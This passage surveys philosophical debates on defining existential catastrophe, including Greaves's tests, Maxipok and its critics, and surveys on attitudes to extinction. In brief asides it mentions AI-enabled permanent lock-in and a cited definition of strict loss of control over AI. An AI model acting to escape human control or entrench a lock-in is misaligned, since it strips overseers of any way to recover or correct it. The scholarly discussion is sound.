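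The test also covers fates worse than extinction, which lose more than 100%. It assumes that extinction would be very bad. If the expected future were worse than no future, the right-hand side would be negative, and an event that changed nothing would pass the test. Greaves says that people who don't think early extinction would be very bad need a different benchmark.

### Finding out about a catastrophe

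The meaning of "suppose that C happens" matters in a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance with reasonable hopes of winning. In fact, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Intuitively, the takeover is the catastrophe, and if the public ever learned of the lock-in, they would only be finding out that a catastrophe had happened.

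Suppose the public's evidence supports a 20% chance that the regime is locked in, which would make the future worth 0, and an 80% chance of overthrowing it and reaching a future worth 100. The future's expected value is then 80. In this case, C is the public's discovery of strong evidence that the regime is locked in.

Conditioning on C means updating the probabilities as we would if we learned that C was true. Evidence this strong is almost never misleading, so the probability of lock-in rises to almost 100% and the expected value falls from 80 to 0. If p_C comes from conditioning, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

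Counterfactual imaging instead considers how things would go if C happened, without changing what came before it. Possible worlds in which the regime is locked in become ones in which people find this out, and possible worlds in which it is vulnerable become ones in which people have strong but misleading evidence that it is locked in. Finding evidence doesn't cause lock-in, so the probabilities are still 20% and 80%, and the expected value is still 80, as long as the misleading evidence doesn't persuade the resistance to give up. Philosophers use the same tool in decision theory to separate what an action causes from what it is only evidence for.

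Greaves prefers imaging because it does not count the discovery as a catastrophe. Carlsmith raises the same problem with subjective probabilities, under which learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe. Imaging avoids this result too, because the universe was that small before we found out.

One reader of the 2015 report objected that if bad news counted as a catastrophe, we could keep expected value high by never researching existential risks. Greaves doesn't think even conditioning would justify avoiding such research, because we probably can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

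Any definition that relies on evidence has trouble with catastrophes everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and people have known this ever since, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Supposing that the takeover happened therefore changes nothing, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under the definition. Greaves's solution is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened.

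Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid these problems by using objective probabilities, which they said they chose so that discovering bad news would not count as a catastrophe. One of them suggested thinking of these as the probabilities that a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign. In Greaves's version, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value, calculated from the objective chances, is much lower at the second date than at the first. In "Secret lock-in", the chance of escape falls to almost nothing at the takeover, regardless of who knows about it, and the later discovery does not change that chance.

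This gives the right answer about the takeover more easily than imaging does. Suppose that before the takeover the future was certain to be worth 100, and that, on the evidence, any new dictatorship had a 20% chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value only to 80, which is too small a loss for an existential catastrophe. Imaging gives the right answer only if we describe the event as "a dictatorship takes over and is locked in".

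The problem with using objective chances is that it's hard to say which ones count. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, then whatever happens always had a 100% chance of happening, and expected value never changes. Greaves thinks the chances would have to come from some higher-level theory, which can give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads even if physics fixes how it will land. But there are many such theories, from chemistry to social science, and it isn't clear which to use. Mainly for this reason, she leans towards evidence and imaging.

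### Measuring the loss without measuring value

All of these calculations require someone to first put a value on possible futures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition uses "value" to mean whatever we care about, which they said they left subjective on purpose. Cremer and Kemp still object that definitions based on expected value are more abstract but very similar versions of Bostrom's "techno-utopian" ones.

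A purely descriptive definition would avoid the problem. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, seems to offer one, although Greaves wrote in 2023 that nobody had done so except in terms of extinction. For the paper's purposes, an existential catastrophe is any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population of the civilisation that humans began. This includes extinction and Greaves's example of climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support, but not a tyranny that keeps the population large and miserable.

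A 2024 post, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, also proposes a measure to use instead of potential: how much an event changes the probability that our descendants will eventually spread to other stars. This probability is easier to define than the value of the future, but it is useful only to people who think most of that value lies in futures where our descendants do spread to other stars.

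### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Greaves would add one descriptive condition to her own definition, that the loss be permanent, to exclude a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In this case, a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value, which is Greaves's own measure, is as great as in extinction. She would still exclude the case because the realistic scenarios that worry people all involve lasting losses, which is a choice about where to direct attention.

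Whether a loss is "permanent" also depends on the date from which we measure the future's value. Measured from today, the total will always be lower because of the victims' suffering. Greaves suggests measuring it from each later date onwards instead, and by that measure it returns to normal after 2200.

Requiring permanence could also bring back the problem with Example B. If we had to wait to see whether the loss lasts, a successful escape would again mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. The definition avoids this if we judge permanence by the probabilities at the time. On the day of the takeover, every later period has lost most of its expected value, whether or not people eventually escape. Greaves doesn't say this explicitly, but she needs something like it to describe an escape as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

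Others differ on how permanent the loss must be. Ord allows for "some remote chance of recovery". Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent when there is no realistic way to restore human influence. Stix and colleagues are stricter. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), they define strict loss of control as harm from which "no action at any given point in the future" would allow society to recover. Read literally, that definition excludes Example B, because a successful revolt would allow recovery.

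If the loss must be permanent, even human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent, sentient species might evolve after us. In an EA Forum comment on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo welcomes the condition for this reason. He estimates only about a 0.05% chance that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would be an existential catastrophe. That is the probability that no intelligent, sentient species appears in a billion years if the average wait is 132 million years. The result depends almost entirely on that average, and we know of only one case in which evolution has produced a species capable of building a civilisation. Greaves and William MacAskill have written that the chances of humanity re-evolving are minuscule, but Grilo's estimate concerns any intelligent, sentient species, and he expects such a species would be roughly as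 good as humans.

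## Is it useful to divide futures into catastrophes and the rest?

Any threshold for existential catastrophe divides possible futures into two groups, and under Maxipok the only goal is to maximise the probability of ending up in the better one. Bostrom called every outcome in that group "okay" in 2002, so a barely okay future counts the same as a superb one.

Bostrom's later argument for Maxipok starts from how much a catastrophe could destroy. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, then ten million billion people could still live. He calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. He considers this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

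Even so, he calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims other than preventing existential catastrophe. He wants it to help set priorities, because altruism is scarce and people tend to direct it to projects that merely feel good. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Some existential risk will always remain, so the worst case is extinction whatever we do, and maximin implies that we should all just enjoy the time we have left.

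In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". If they instead range continuously from bad to good, he wrote, the concept becomes "a less useful tool", and people need a more complicated calculation.

### A world government that prevents extinction

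MacAskill and Assadi think we are in the second situation, and they use a hypothetical case called "Strong World Government" to show how following Maxipok can then lead to bad choices. In this case, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

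Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives without the government. Without it, humanity has a 99% chance of V, which is worth 0.99V. With it, humanity is certain to get 0.95V. The change is

0.01V − 0.05V = −0.04V

Maxipok favours the government anyway, because a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe and so doesn't count against it. On these numbers, the government would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1% worse or removed a risk greater than 5%.

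MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action in the same way. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available:

Overall impact = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

- P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the action and the baseline.
- K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future under each, given that no existential catastrophe happens.

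The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second is its "trajectory impact". For the world government, they are 0.01V and −0.05V. Maxipok is based only on existential impact. The formula also sets the value of an existential catastrophe at zero, so making a catastrophe less terrible doesn't count as an improvement.

### Do futures fall into two groups?

Maxipok would be a good guide if trajectory impacts were always tiny. MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders rely on a premise they call Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and that nothing we do can produce a result in between.

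Maxipok follows if people can also change the probability of ending up in the bad group, and if differences within each group are very small compared with the gap between them. The second condition is demanding. A future worth 95 is surely in the same group as one worth 100, yet in the world government case those five points outweigh a one-point cut in the risk of extinction. If people can cut the risk by at most one percentage point, the good futures have to differ in value by much less than 1%.

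One reason to expect two groups is that good societies might keep improving until they are close to perfect. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve, say, 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might find out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of being persuaded by it.

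A defender of convergence can answer that extreme wealth would make even selfish people generous. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit of x adds less than the last, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. Someone with the resources of a galaxy would soon run out of worthwhile things to buy for themselves, so even if they cared only a little about doing good, they would spend nearly everything else on it.

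But some selfish wishes have no such limit. People might want to live as long as possible or to collect as many star systems as they can. They might also be wrong about what is good and use the galaxy's resources to build endless temples to their god. The argument gives a reason to think rich people are more likely to act on their ideals, but that helps only if the ideals are right.

Futures would also fall into two groups if there were a low ceiling on how good a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free. Intuitively, we shouldn't give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future would be. If value has a ceiling that this utopia nearly reaches, most futures in which humanity does well might be about equally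 good.

However, the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, or there would be little left to protect. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, what we should do today also depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared. And if the universe already contains a vast amount of value, our contribution is only a small step along the curve. The curve is nearly straight over such a small step, so in practice someone who believed in the ceiling would behave much like someone who didn't.

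A more serious problem is that there seems to be no matching floor on how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, however bad the first one was. The reachable universe has roughly ten billion trillion star systems. If one of them could hold a nearly ideal future, a universe full of torment would be at least that many times as bad as the ideal future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a universe would then make the expected value of human survival negative. Someone who accepted the ceiling without a floor might have to favour human extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

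Dichotomy could be true even without convergence or a ceiling if the best use of resources were far better than nearly every other use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If typical good uses of resources produce less than a thousandth as much value as valorium, a future that doesn't aim for valorium is worth almost nothing by comparison.

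The best uses of matter have to be compared with the uses that future people are likely to choose. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that people will choose worthless ones. Most arrangements aren't cars either, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The evidence on how the likely uses compare is thin. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that extremes matter a lot. On the other hand, our senses of light, sound and weight respond roughly to the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too.

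MacAskill and Assadi also pose a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most of us would probably take the guarantee, which suggests that we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, and other beings might have experiences better than we can imagine. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

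### Shares of the future

Their best argument against Dichotomy works even if valorium exists. Different groups might divide up space, and only some might want to produce valorium. If those groups controlled 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and raising their share to 31% would make the future better without preventing any existential catastrophe. One person could also divide a budget between good causes and selfish ones.

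A commenter on the EA Forum replied that this depends on the number of groups. With a vast number of territories, the good and bad ones would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value, and the priority would again be to survive until the division. That is a good point if the groups choose their values independently. If an ideology spreads to most of them before they leave Earth, the average will depend on how good or bad that ideology is.

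*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues from uncertainty. If we aren't sure whether futures fall into two groups, averaging over the possibilities gives a distribution with some probability in the middle. Dichotomy might still dominate the average if far more is at stake when it is true. But giving extra weight to theories with higher stakes is a problem, because someone can always propose a theory on which the best futures are a hundred times better still, and it's hard to justify being a hundred times less confident in it.

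This matters only if smaller changes last, and MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways they could. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. People could order such a system to enforce a constitution, and it could keep copies of itself and compare them with the original to check that its goals hadn't drifted. The other is space settlement. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first could keep it indefinitely. Even a dictator who is secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive before those years end.

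They would focus on "grand challenges" instead of existential catastrophe. These are events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The 5% loss in the world government case is fifty times that threshold. Their proposals include requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

### Can a rule of thumb be false?

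*Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, drew several objections on the EA Forum. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, calls it a "type error" to ask what follows if Maxipok is false, because a rule of thumb can't be true or false. A few bad answers don't refute such a rule. The test is how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow.

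This is fair to Bostrom, who never said that the rule always works. MacAskill and Assadi do make clear in the full paper that they are testing a more precise claim: in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have endorsed this claim even when he broadly accepted Maxipok. He says that before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding something better. In his view, the paper offers suggestions but doesn't show that people who followed them would do better on average.

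He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. He accepts that there would be exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

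The weaker claim is more plausible than the original, and it would be enough to make Maxipok useful. But nobody has good evidence about how much value we would lose through most lock-ins, and Cotton-Barratt offers his claim as an intuition. Even if the claim is true of most lock-ins, it could mislead us if the exceptions are the ones we can most easily influence.

Another commenter defended Maxipok on political grounds. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to lock in. A rule that covers only disasters therefore requires less agreement between them. This advantage is smaller if the rule covers all existential catastrophes rather than just extinction, because rival governments may also disagree about what counts as a dystopia.

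### Must extinction be bad?

Maxipok treats every existential catastrophe as something to avoid, which assumes that they are all bad. People disagree about whether even extinction, the benchmark in Greaves's test, is bad.

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so they consider the loss of a long and happy future enormous. The implications of a person-affecting view are less clear. It roughly says that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who are never born don't exist to be worse off. Views that put much more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness are also less likely to imply that extinction is bad. Some argue that humans harm animals so much that our early extinction would be good on balance, even by total utilitarian standards.

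Greaves expects that people with these views would still want a word for disasters such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. The benchmark they use instead would depend on why they don't mind extinction. Those who object to how we treat animals could measure a catastrophe by the value of the human lives lost and leave out the animals.

Bostrom has taken two different positions on whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002, he said that if it really were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, then humanity's voluntary extinction would not be an existential disaster. His category of "bangs" rested on the implicit assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing. By 2013, he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that might be relatively benign according to some theories of value. He added that being bad all things considered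 is "not part of the definition", though he thought most existential catastrophes probably would be bad.

### What people think about extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports surveys of 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford's students. In an initial study of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad.

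The main experiments tested whether people find it uniquely bad, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Parfit thought that the second was much greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. (His version had a nuclear war that killed 99%, and the researchers lowered the figure to make recovery more believable.)

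The researchers gave other groups different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. The researchers asked a third group to remember the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that any surviving humans would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who thought the second difference was greater.

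| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The last column comes from a separate study of 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They were recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. In the two public samples, every increase over the original question was statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation.

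Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the future. If only the immediate victims count, killing 80% of people does most of the harm that killing everyone would do. More people agreed with Parfit when they were reminded to consider the long-term future or told that it would be a utopia, which suggests that the original answers weren't firm moral convictions.

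However, the utopian version of the prompt also told people that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so the promise of a wonderful future may not explain the whole increase. Parfit's view also depends on expecting a long and good future, which the utopian version guaranteed. In the initial study, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and someone with that expectation could give the original answer after careful thought.

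### Can the definition leave values out?

Cremer and Kemp argue that vague definitions hide disagreements like these. "Potential" and "value" sound neutral because they are left undefined. But Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp see no reason why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They think Bostrom's openly transhumanist account is at least transparent, because readers can see which values they would need to reject.

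Cremer and Kemp also consider Ord's plan for humanity circular. He suggests first making ourselves safe from existential risks and then taking a long time to work out together what our potential is, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. They object that we can't tell which risks threaten our potential until we know what it is. They concede that some events, such as an asteroid strike, would rule out many futures that people might want. The objection is therefore strongest for stagnation, collapse and dystopia, which some people may see as catastrophes and others as acceptable futures.

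Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science from the ethics. Some researchers would study what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, and how likely it is. Others would study whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. The first group could then estimate the probability of extinction without settling what the future is worth. But somebody would still have to decide which surviving societies count as existential catastrophes, and Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

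A purely descriptive definition would go further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that it might have some advantages. It could make the subject easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage talk of values, and it would work differently when people disagree about values.

Greaves doubts that either consideration is a good enough reason. Scientists can keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and use it to choose which events to study, then describe those events in neutral language. Cremer and Kemp want a similar division of labour. Greaves also warns that anyone who replaces evaluative terms with descriptive ones has to rely on their own beliefs about which events are bad, so their values still affect which definition they choose.

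A descriptive definition doesn't end the disagreement either. Under Bostrom's 2013 rule, a pessimist who thinks it better never to have lived can agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe but deny that it would be bad. Under the 2002 rule, the same pessimist would deny that it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves sees no clear reason to think that arguing about whether extinction would be bad is more or less productive than arguing about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.
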